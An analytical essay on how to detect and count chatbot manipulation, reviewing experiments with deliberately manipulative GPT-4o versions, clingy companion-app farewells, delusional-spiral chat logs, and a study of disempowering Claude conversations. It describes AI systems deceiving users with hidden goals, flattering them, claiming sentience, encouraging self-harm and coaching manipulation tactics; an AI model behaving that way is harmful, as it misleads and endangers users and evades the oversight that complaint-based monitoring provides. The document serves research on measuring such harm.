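Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recorded how far a chatbot moved people's choices and how many people mentioned manipulation afterwards. Their 233 participants each worked through three hypothetical scenarios, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The researchers designed one of the four options in each scenario to be best for the person in it and the other three to be harmful, for example a product with hidden subscription fees.

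Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of three versions of GPT-4o:

- A neutral version tried to help the user.
- A manipulative version had the hidden goal of steering the user towards one of the harmful options.
- A third version had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics to use.

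At the end, participants answered open questions about whether the chatbot had been helpful and their overall impressions. The researchers didn't ask about manipulation, but they counted how many participants brought it up, for instance by saying the chatbot seemed to have an ulterior motive.

| | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Participants who mentioned manipulation | Participants who found the chatbot helpful |
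|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: neutral | 28.3% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Purchases: hidden goal | 61.4% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| Purchases: hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: neutral | 12.8% | 2.5% | 87.1% |
| Emotional problems: hidden goal | 42.3% | 8.1% | 86.4% |
| Emotional problems: hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 9.7% | 75.6% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, but the ones in the table fit the effect sizes that the researchers report.)

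The hidden goal raised the share of harmful shifts by roughly 30 percentage points in both kinds of scenario, and far fewer people voiced any suspicion. Subtracting one column from the other would be wrong, because shifts are counted as a share of decisions (three per person) and mentions of manipulation as a share of people. Some of the people who mentioned manipulation may also have resisted it.

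The number of mentions is also only a minimum for how many participants noticed, because a participant could have had doubts and written about something else. It may still be the more useful figure for a provider, because real users also have to volunteer their suspicions.

Sabour and colleagues conclude from the high helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. I doubt that the ratings show this, because people can find someone helpful even when they know he has an interest in influencing them, such as a salesman on commission.

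In the purchase scenarios, giving the chatbot a list of tactics did not make it more effective, but about twice as many people mentioned manipulation. The percentages are consistent with 11 of 38 people, compared with 5 of 38 for the chatbot that had only a hidden goal, and this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, suspicion depended on how conspicuous the tactics were and had little to do with how well they worked. Counting complaints would then make one chatbot look twice as bad as another that did the same harm.

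In the scenarios about emotional problems, the three versions did not differ significantly in how often people mentioned manipulation. This is perhaps partly because the chatbot with tactics often tried to make people feel good, and people probably have less reason to suspect a chatbot that reassures them. It used this tactic, called pleasure induction, in 45.8% of its responses in these scenarios, compared with 29.8% in the purchase scenarios. At least one person who talked to the neutral version also mentioned manipulation, so mentioning it does not prove that it happened.

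None of the participants faced the consequences of their choices. Someone who really bought the fitness tracker might have discovered its hidden fees on her next bank statement. Outside the laboratory, people may therefore notice more often that they were misled, at least when the harm is easy to see.

### When a companion app won't let go

People who suspect they were misled do not necessarily want to complain. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

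The researchers first had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 with each of six popular apps, and end every conversation with a farewell. Two of them then judged whether the replies were manipulative. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

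In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion named Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random, and participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a single exchange from a fictional app. They rated how manipulative the reply seemed and how likely they would be to give up the app or speak badly of it to others.

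| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Intention to give up the app (0–100) | Intention to speak badly of it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 | 35 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 | 36 |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids her to go | 63 seconds | 74 | 67 |
| It demands an answer before she goes | 55 seconds | 60 | 52 |
| It protests that she is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 | 39 |
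| It says that it exists only for her and needs her | 42 seconds | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. Readers also rated all five as more manipulative, so they recognised each tactic to some degree, at least once a questionnaire had raised the subject. But the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, kept people about six times as long as the neutral goodbye without significantly affecting their intention to give up the app or speak badly of it. A company that kept removing whichever tactic drew the most complaints would start with the arm-grabbing and might never remove the promise of one more thing.

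De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the one-more-thing reply with 1,160 people. The reply made them more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which participants had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to hold them by the arm.

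The two experiments used different people and slightly different neutral replies, and the readers had no attachment to the fictional app. Someone who has talked to the same companion daily for a year might forgive a clingy farewell more easily, or might not see it as a tactic. Stated intentions may also overstate what people would do, because saying that one would warn others takes less effort than warning them.

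### How many victims complain?

Research on consumer fraud gives some idea of how many people who notice they were misled go on to report it. In a 2017 survey, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that 15.9% of respondents had been victims of fraud, which corresponds to roughly 40 million American adults. Fraudulent weight-loss products were among the most common kinds.

Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 to see what victims did next. Victims complained to somebody other than family and friends in about 45% of cases, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies about consumer fraud*. That figure includes complaints to the seller or manufacturer, so the share who complained to an authority was smaller.

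The 45% mostly measures reporting, because a survey can count only victims who can say what happened to them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the highest rate of voiced suspicion was about 29%. If the same share of manipulated users became suspicious enough to say so, and 45% of those complained to somebody, about 13% of manipulated users would leave any trace. This is only a rough illustration, since it combines fraud victims with people choosing imaginary fitness trackers, and complaints to sellers are spread over many companies' records.

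Complaints to the FTC go into a database called Consumer Sentinel, which investigators search for patterns. The economist Raval notes in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* that these complaints are unverified. In 2020 Raval compared the database with lists of victims from fraud cases over nine mass-marketing scams. As few as 1 in 2,500 victims had complained where the average loss was $40 to $90, compared with closer to 1 in 10 where losses were much larger.

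These rates cover both noticing and reporting, because the victims' names came from the fraud cases and not from the victims themselves. At the lowest rate, a false deadline that cost 10,000 people forty dollars each would produce about four complaints to the FTC. A provider might hear from more people, because a report button in an app takes less effort than a government website, but Dana's twelve dollars a month is less than any of these losses.

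### Whose complaints arrive?

Missing reports matter more because people who complain often differ from those who don't. This selection bias can distort comparisons between groups as well as totals.

Raval found that areas with many college graduates complained at much higher rates. Heavily Hispanic areas complained less than others, and heavily Black areas complained more. An analyst who used complaints to measure fraud would conclude that heavily Hispanic areas suffered less of it.

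The FTC's 2018 study *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* accounted for how often people in each area became victims. According to Consumer Action's *New report* (2018), it found that people in heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain, and people in heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely. One reason Consumer Action reports is that people are generally reluctant and embarrassed to report fraud.

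Heavily Black areas could produce more complaints overall but fewer per victim if they have more victims. Suppose fraudsters cheat 50 of the 1,000 people in one area, and 20% of the victims complain. That makes 10 complaints. In a heavily Black area of the same size, they cheat 100 people, and each victim is 44% less likely to complain. About 11% of them complain, which makes 11 complaints.

Anderson's surveys agree with the community data about education. Latino victims also complained less in his surveys, though the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. He found no significant relationship between age and complaining. The community figures compare neighbourhoods, so they may not hold for every individual. Still, an AI provider that compared complaint rates between two countries, or between English and Spanish speakers, could be misled by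 differences in how readily people complain.

Anderson explains that the FTC designed one of its fraud surveys partly to check whether its complaint database was representative of what consumers had experienced. A provider could similarly survey a random sample of its users, so that they wouldn't have to seek out a complaint form. Statisticians can also correct for some missing reports once they know who tends to stay silent. But a survey would still miss users who never noticed they were misled and those who refuse to answer.

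### A complaint without a transcript

Someone who believes a chatbot misled her can complain to the FTC, as she could about any other product. Her complaint would show that she objects and why. If a dozen people who have never met describe the same behaviour in the same month, investigators have good reason to look into it.

Without the transcript, however, they can't check what the chatbot said. The user may have asked it to play a character, or told it something earlier that makes an odd reply reasonable. She may also misremember what she believed before the conversation, as the students in the 1973 experiment did, and so leave out the change in belief that an investigator would want to know about.

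Providers are in a better position because they usually hold the conversation and can link a report to a particular message. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to examine how 32 generative AI products, six of them eBay's own, ask for feedback. Common problems included hard-to-find forms and unclear wording. They also cite an analysis which concluded that ChatGPT's feedback interface encourages quick judgements about performance. A thumbs-down on Dana's conversation could mean that the chatbot lied about the price, or that it got her grocery budget wrong.

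Frik and colleagues argue that user feedback can be a cheap and representative way to monitor a system after release. The fraud research gives reason to doubt that the feedback will be representative unless someone checks that it is. Better reporting forms should raise the share of people who report, but they may also attract people with milder problems. Complaints could then double after a form is redesigned, even if the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

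### Nineteen chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied chat transcripts, which consumer complaints usually lack. They examined delusional spirals, in which a user comes to hold delusional beliefs over a long series of conversations, often with the chatbot's encouragement. They did not set out to label manipulation, but several of the behaviours they recorded are relevant to it, such as a chatbot claiming that it alone understands the user.

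From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to fill in a survey and upload their conversations. They recruited through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. Relatives shared some of the logs, so those users may not have noticed anything wrong themselves.

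The researchers dropped logs that were not in English, were difficult to parse or showed no evidence of delusions. That left 19 users, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

The team read samples of the logs and listed 53 behaviours, which they later reduced to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every message. It agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time on 560 test messages, but its reliability varied widely between behaviours. It agreed with the raters barely more often than chance on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers checked every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and rejected 12 of the 81 suicidal flags and 51 of the 133 violent ones.

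Moore and colleagues found that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or affirmed her ideas. The chatbots gave the user or her ideas grand significance in 37.5% of messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

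The logs also show why someone who notices a problem might not report it. One participant told the chatbot that it had perhaps lied unknowingly, and promised not to abandon it after a single fight.

### Why the logs give neither a rate nor a cause

Nobody can tell from 19 harmed users how often chatbots harm people. The researchers don't know how many users had similar conversations, or how many were harmed but never saw the invitation. All 19 users in the sample showed delusional thinking, but the researchers had removed every log that did not show it, so we can't infer from this how common it is.

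The sample can't establish a cause either. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. To judge whether these claims contributed to the delusions, we would need to know how often the chatbot made them to people who came to no harm. Suppose someone collected logs from 190 equally heavy users without delusions. If the chatbot had made such claims to 180 of them, the share would be about 95% in both groups, and the claims would not be associated with delusions. If it had made them to only 19, or 10%, the association would be very strong.

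Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a case-control study. It could show which behaviours are more common among harmed users, but it would not give the rate of harm, because the researcher decides how many people go into each group. An association also would not show what caused what. In the 19 logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, people already absorbed in a conversation may be more inclined to romance, or loneliness could lead to both.

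Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the sample is unrepresentative and warn against using their list of behaviours to identify delusional conversations, because many of the behaviours also occur in ordinary ones.

A later test shows how much selecting harmful conversations can exaggerate how badly a chatbot usually behaves. For *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team picked out stretches of the logs in which the chatbot had behaved in ways that concerned them. They then gave a range of models the same conversations, up to each of the user's messages, and scored the new replies. GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original replies. When it answered again, the rate of delusion-related behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the originals. The researchers had expected a large gap because they had chosen harmful conversations. Part of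 the gap may also exist because the models saw at most 20 messages of conversations that had often been far longer. Either way, treating the original logs as typical of GPT-4o would have made it seem worse than it was.

### What reports can reveal

Reports are still worth considering. A single genuine transcript proves that a chatbot can do something, however rarely it does it. Reports may also miss a smaller share of cases where the harm is greatest, as the difference between cheap and costly scams suggests.

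Reports can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for. A process-based detector checks only for the tactics on its list, and an experiment measures only the outcomes its designers chose. Few people listing manipulative cues a few years ago would have thought of what Moore and colleagues found in the logs. Some users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one session to the next, and worried that the company would erase it. One user started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

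Something similar happened on a smaller scale after De Freitas and colleagues ran their experiment with Jessie. A participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, and others joined in, calling the chatbot clingy and possessive. One compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide if he left her. The researchers say these unsolicited complaints prompted them to study whether manipulative farewells drive users away, in the experiment that separated the tactics people resent from the ones they tolerate.

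Once a report has revealed a problem, researchers can study it with better methods. Moore and colleagues used the logs to build DelusionEval, and found a weakness that tests with short conversations would have missed. After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the ordinary short context, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation.

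## What does regret show about how a choice was made?

Suppose Dana has paid for the budgeting app's plan for three months and tells the company she wishes she hadn't. Her message doesn't yet show that the chatbot manipulated her, because she could be regretting any of three things.

| What Dana regrets | What she might say | What would make her right |
|---|---|---|
| The result | "I wish I still had the money" | She would be better off if she had not subscribed |
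| The choice | "I should have known better" | What she knew at the time was a good reason not to subscribe |
| The influence | "I wish it hadn't rushed me" | The chatbot influenced her in a way she has good reason to object to |

Dana can have one kind of regret without the others. If she lost her job in the second month, she may regret the result but still think she chose sensibly. She may also keep the plan but resent the influence if she discovers that the deadline was false. Only regret about the influence concerns how the chatbot treated her, but answers to the survey question "Do you regret this purchase?" will include all three kinds, as will answers to a survey about regretted videos.

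### Unlucky buyers and contented victims

Some people regret a choice that nobody manipulated. Suppose a chatbot accurately tells 1,000 people that a fund has a one-in-five chance of losing money over the next year, and they all buy it knowing the risk. Suppose 60% of those who lose money regret buying, and 5% of the rest do. In an ordinary year 200 people lose money, and 160 of the 1,000 regret their choice. If the market crashes and 800 lose money, 490 regret it, about three times as many, although the chatbot gave the same advice.

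Suppose a second chatbot sells the same fund to another 1,000 people by hiding the risk, but in a boom year when only 50 of them lose money. If nobody finds out what it hid, and people react to gains and losses as before, about 78 will regret buying. An assessor who compared the chatbots by regret would conclude that the dishonest one was twice as good as the honest one, which sold the fund in an ordinary year.

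The second chatbot's other customers are contented victims, people who were manipulated but have no complaint. Most are content because they made money and never learned about the risk. Others might learn what happened and not mind, like someone who is glad that a friend's guilt trip stopped her from returning to an abusive partner. The hardest cases are people who are content because the manipulation changed what they want.

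### Judging decisions by their results

Asking users to ignore how things turned out and say only whether they chose well may not reliably separate the first two kinds of regret. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people have trouble ignoring the outcome when they judge a decision, even when they have all the relevant facts.

In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students knew everything the doctor had known, so the result gave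 them no new information about the quality of his decision.

A later experiment used simple bets. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300, and he would learn the outcome of the bet either way. Participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30.

| Decision | Rating when it turned out well | Rating when it turned out badly |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor chooses the bypass operation (−3 to 3) | 0.85 | −0.05 |
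| The patient chooses it himself (−3 to 3) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The man bets on winning $300 (−30 to 30) | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| The man takes the $200 (−30 to 30) | 15.1, when the bet would have lost | 9.3, when the bet would have won |

In the last row, the man received $200 either way. Participants still thought less of his decision when he had missed a larger prize. A user could likewise regret a sound choice because an alternative she turned down did unexpectedly well.

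Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but on average those seven still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had favoured the successful decisions. In another experiment, the researchers excluded the ratings of people who thought outcomes should matter, and the bias remained. The bias also affected predictions of how competent the doctor would be in future.

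In the final experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the share of red cards in the other, the mystery deck, was unknown. In one condition the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck contained few red ones, but less sense after a red card. Yet when the classmate drew two red cards, 13 participants became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate drew two black cards, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

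The samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes a preregistered replication of the first experiment, with 692 people recruited online, in which outcomes again affected how people rated decisions. A more important limitation is that Baron and Hershey's participants judged other people's decisions. The researchers didn't test whether people judge their own past choices the same way, though they cite related experiments that suggest it. The two cases may differ because people might remember the reasons for their own choices.

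Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Dana doesn't know everything about the chatbot's advice, so if a fund it recommended collapses, she can reasonably wonder whether it left something out. Regret about a result is a fair reason to open the transcript. The assessor who reads it should preferably not know how the investment turned out, because outcome bias could affect the label.

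### Would she have resisted the influence?

Some philosophers give a person's own judgement of her past a central role in deciding whether she is autonomous, meaning roughly that she governs herself. On John Christman's account, what she has to judge is how she came to have a desire, and it doesn't matter whether satisfying it made her happy. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions from Christman's paper "Autonomy and Personal History". In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

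- she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance was not due to something that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational.

This test gives the right answer in several cases where ordinary regret doesn't. The unlucky investor passes, because she would not have objected to an accurate description of the fund. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after a chatbot shows her good evidence probably passes too. Dana fails if she would have resisted on realising that the deadline was false, even if she likes the plan and never finds out.

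The test also depends on the user's own standards, so an assessor doesn't have to decide whether a budgeting plan is a good purchase for someone on Dana's income. This reduces the risk of treating poor people's choices as signs of manipulation.

Open pressure is harder to classify. Suppose Dana recognises a guilt trip, dislikes it and gives in anyway. She was paying attention, so whether she passes the test depends on whether disliking the pressure counts as resisting it. The test was also designed to assess autonomy, and some philosophers think a manipulated person can remain autonomous.

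In practice, an assessor would have to explain to the user how the influence worked and ask what she thinks of it now, as in proposals to let users withdraw consent after disclosure. The result would depend on how strong an objection the assessor requires. According to Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, many accounts of autonomy require people to identify with their desires, and Christman later argued for requiring only that they not be alienated from them, a change Quante criticises. Suppose 100 users learn how a chatbot influenced them, and 30 endorse the resulting desire, 20 reject it and 50 are indifferent. Then 70 users lack autonomy if it requires identification, but only 20 do if it requires just the absence of alienation.

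### When the influence has changed the judge

A serious objection to retrospective judgement is that it can be circular, because the influence under investigation may have changed the values the person uses to judge it.

Suppose Omar used to spend most evenings with friends. Over a year, a companion app persuades him that people are unreliable and that he is better off with the app. When a researcher explains how it did this, Omar sincerely says he is grateful, but he may feel that way only because the app persuaded him.

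*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) sets out this problem formally. Researchers often model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. If *R* represents what a person wants, using a standard MDP means assuming that what she wants never changes.

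The paper replaces this with a Dynamic Reward MDP, which has a whole family of reward functions, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. Each value of θ stands for a different set of preferences that the person might have, and the AI can influence which set she has. The same step, in which action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, can then receive different scores:

*R*<sub>θ₁</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≠ *R*<sub>θ₂</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

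For Omar, an evening with the app instead of his friends might score −5 by his old preferences and +5 by his new ones. An assessor who counts only the new score will conclude that the app has done him good. Always trusting the old score is no better. A student who hated mathematics might have scored an evening of algebra at −5, then at +5 after a year with an inspiring teacher. Her scores are identical to Omar's, so an assessor can't tell from them which of the two was manipulated.

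The paper warns that existing AI training methods may systematically reward questionable influence when people's preferences can change. The example is a problem for effect-based labels even without any training, because an assessor who asks Omar what he thinks now would count a thorough manipulation as a success.

One reply is that, under Christman's second condition, Omar's approval doesn't count if the app stopped him from thinking critically, for instance by discouraging him from talking to anyone who might disagree with it. This seems right, but an assessor applying the condition has to look at what the app did and decide whether it inhibited reflection, so the label depends on a judgement about the process as well as on Omar's opinion.

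Another possibility is to ask people beforehand. Omar could have told the app at the start that he didn't want to see less of his friends, and the app could not yet have influenced that answer. But people can't foresee every change they would welcome. The student, for example, might have asked her teacher never to mention algebra again. An assessor could instead label an influence only when a person's earlier and later selves agree about it, but Omar's disagree, so this method would leave the cases that cause the most concern unlabelled.

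A more modest reply is that most influences don't change most of a person's values. A false deadline may make Dana buy a budgeting plan, but it won't make her stop caring whether people lie to her. If she learns about the lie, her judgement of it should be about as trustworthy as it would have been before the conversation. The circularity objection is therefore much stronger in the case of a companion app that someone has used for a year than in the case of a single sales conversation.

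An app's influence on its users can distort their later judgments of it, but this casts more doubt on approval than on regret. If the app has spent a year making Omar fond of it and he still objects to how it treated him, he objects despite its influence. His objection is better evidence about that treatment than his gratitude would be, but it isn't proof. A rival company, or a friend who dislikes AI, could have persuaded him that the app tricked him.

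### Looking for regret in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of both regret and misplaced conviction in 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The study was about "situational disempowerment", which is broader than manipulation. A conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. A chatbot can do this by making an honest mistake, or by writing a requested love letter that doesn't sound like the user.

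Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, from none to severe. On 50 conversations that people had also rated, its rating matched theirs exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

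The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that a user might be easier to influence, and found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

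Claude rarely made things up in the conversations that could distort beliefs. More often it was sycophantic, telling people they were right that others were conspiring against them or that they were divine. Users typically asked for this validation and built on it. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the theory of manipulation. A chatbot that flatters people because they like it isn't giving them reasons, but it may not be hiding anything either.

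Some of the people Claude helped to manipulate were not its users. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages for users to send and advised them on psychological manipulation tactics. Anthropic cannot learn from these transcripts whether the recipients regretted anything.

### When regret counted

For conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the researchers had Claude check whether it had happened. Their instructions treated regret differently depending on what the chatbot might have distorted.

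| What the chatbot distorted | Evidence needed in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| An action | The user acted because of the chatbot and expressed regret, resentment or recognition that the action did not reflect her own judgement or values | 0.018% |
| A belief | The user adopted a false belief, became surer of it or acted on it because of the conversation | 0.048% |
| A value judgement | The user took on a value from the chatbot and later regretted or disowned it for that reason | None found |

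These shares correspond to about 270 distorted actions and 720 distorted beliefs. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.016–0.021% and 0.045–0.052%.

Under the instructions for actions, "regret alone is insufficient", and the user has to connect what she did with the chatbot's influence. "I made a terrible decision last week" doesn't count, and neither does regret over something a friend suggested. The instructions also exclude people who made up their own minds and were unlucky. In effect, the researchers tried to count only regret about the influence.

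They probably didn't succeed completely. They cite statements such as "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" as evidence of a causal link. But a good email can backfire, and Baron and Hershey's participants often thought less of a sound decision because it had turned out badly. The statement also can't show what the user would have done without the AI. Someone who blames Claude for a message to her former boyfriend might have sent him a similar one anyway.

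Still, some of the regrets were about more than the result. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Several said afterwards that the words weren't really theirs, or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

In another group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe, for example, that intelligence services were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. These cases are better evidence of how often people regret a distortion, because they could be included without any expression of regret. Most of the users expressed continued belief rather than regret, so a monitor that relied on expressions of regret would have missed most of these cases.

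But the researchers saw only one conversation per user, so these people may have changed their minds later. The lack of distorted value judgements is also hard to interpret, because a case counted only if someone adopted a value and disowned it within a single conversation. People who regret a change in their values usually take longer than that.

### Why the rates are a lower bound

Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound on how often Claude disempowers people. As with complaints, users may not notice anything went wrong, or may not come back to say so. The screening step also lost some relevant conversations, and in a separate test it discarded 11.7% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

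Whether the figures are too low also depends on how often Claude flagged innocent conversations. The researchers describe 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions. If Claude wrongly found regret over a distorted action in 1% of those, about 130 of the 270 cases would be mistakes. The researchers refined Claude's instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of genuine examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many when they searched a larger dataset for those examples. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't give an error rate, and they say their estimates are not precise.

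Some of these users may have regretted following honest advice, so even a reliable lower bound on disempowerment would not be a lower bound on manipulation.

### Thumbs up for a false belief

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers applied the same classifiers to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than this baseline, whether the distortion would affect beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations in which someone had adopted a false belief also received more approval than the baseline. Those in which someone regretted an action or disowned a value judgement received substantially less.

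The ratings for distorted actions are low partly because the researchers used regret to help identify those actions. Someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. People who followed similar advice and never regretted it are not in the group, so their ratings can't raise its average. The low ratings therefore don't show that people notice distorted actions and rate the chatbot lower because of them.

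The high ratings for conversations in which users adopted false beliefs are probably also partly a result of how those conversations were identified. One sign that a user had adopted a false belief was thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and grateful people tend to give good ratings. This problem affects the finding about potential less, because a conversation can qualify without the user reporting any consequence. But the instructions for severe potential to distort beliefs mention that the user rarely pushes back, which again favours satisfied users.

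The baseline may also exaggerate the difference. Approval of all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and potential for distortion became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Conversations with such potential therefore came disproportionately from months when users were giving more thumbs up overall. Comparing them with other conversations from the same month would have been fairer.

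The researchers don't know why potential for distortion became more common. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have begun rating it.

Users' ratings give no sign that they generally dislike conversations with potential for distortion. Approval right after a conversation is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong, and training a chatbot on it could be dangerous.

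Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training to reflect what people prefer. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model pick the best. Giving it more replies to pick from did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that one might expect from the raw ratings, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

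The researchers recommend that future studies interview users and follow them across several conversations. That could show how many people who were still convinced at the end of a chat later regretted it.

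## What did studies of regretted recommendations find?

Before chatbots became common, researchers were asking people what they regretted online, mostly on platforms built around recommender systems. The main studies cover YouTube between 2020 and 2022, Instagram in 2021, and Twitter (now X) up to early 2023. Their percentages are weak evidence about those products today, but anyone planning to survey chatbot users can learn from how the researchers collected and counted their data.

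### A browser button for regrets

In July 2020 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began testing RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers in 190 countries had installed it by the end of May 2021. Only 1,662 of them, about 4%, sent any reports, for a total of 3,362 from 91 countries.

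Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that volunteers could decide what counted as a bad experience. Their reports included conspiracy theories about the US election, a gory video of jokes that end in tragedy, and a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*. Research assistants from the University of Exeter then checked about a third of the reports against YouTube's rules. From their judgements, Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended, which would mean that the rules allowed nearly nine in ten of the videos people regretted.

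The extension was better at recording immediate reactions than regret that developed slowly. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* notes in its online summary that regret sometimes emerges only after weeks or months of recommendations. But a volunteer had to report one particular video, and could attach at most the last five YouTube pages from the previous five hours. Someone who gradually came to regret a year of viewing had no obvious video to report.

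### Seventy-one per cent of what?

The study's best-known finding is that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos that volunteers regretted watching. To tell whether volunteers regretted recommended videos more often than others, we also need to know what share of all the videos they watched was recommended. In 2018 a YouTube executive said that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of the time people spent watching. If recommendations also supplied 70% of the videos that volunteers watched, they would account for about 70% of the regrets even if volunteers were no more likely to regret a recommended video than any other.

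However, YouTube's figure is a share of watch time, whereas Mozilla's is a share of videos. If someone searches for a two-hour lecture and then watches six recommended ten-minute clips, recommendations account for a third of her watch time but six of her seven videos. YouTube's figure therefore can't confirm or refute Mozilla's headline, although it shows that 71% means little by itself.

Mozilla had a better basis for calculating rates, because its extension recorded how many videos each volunteer watched and how they reached them. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos, compared with 9.6 per 10,000 found by searching. The report gives the first rate as 40% higher, although the published figures work out to about 45%. In absolute terms, the difference is about one extra report for every 2,300 videos.

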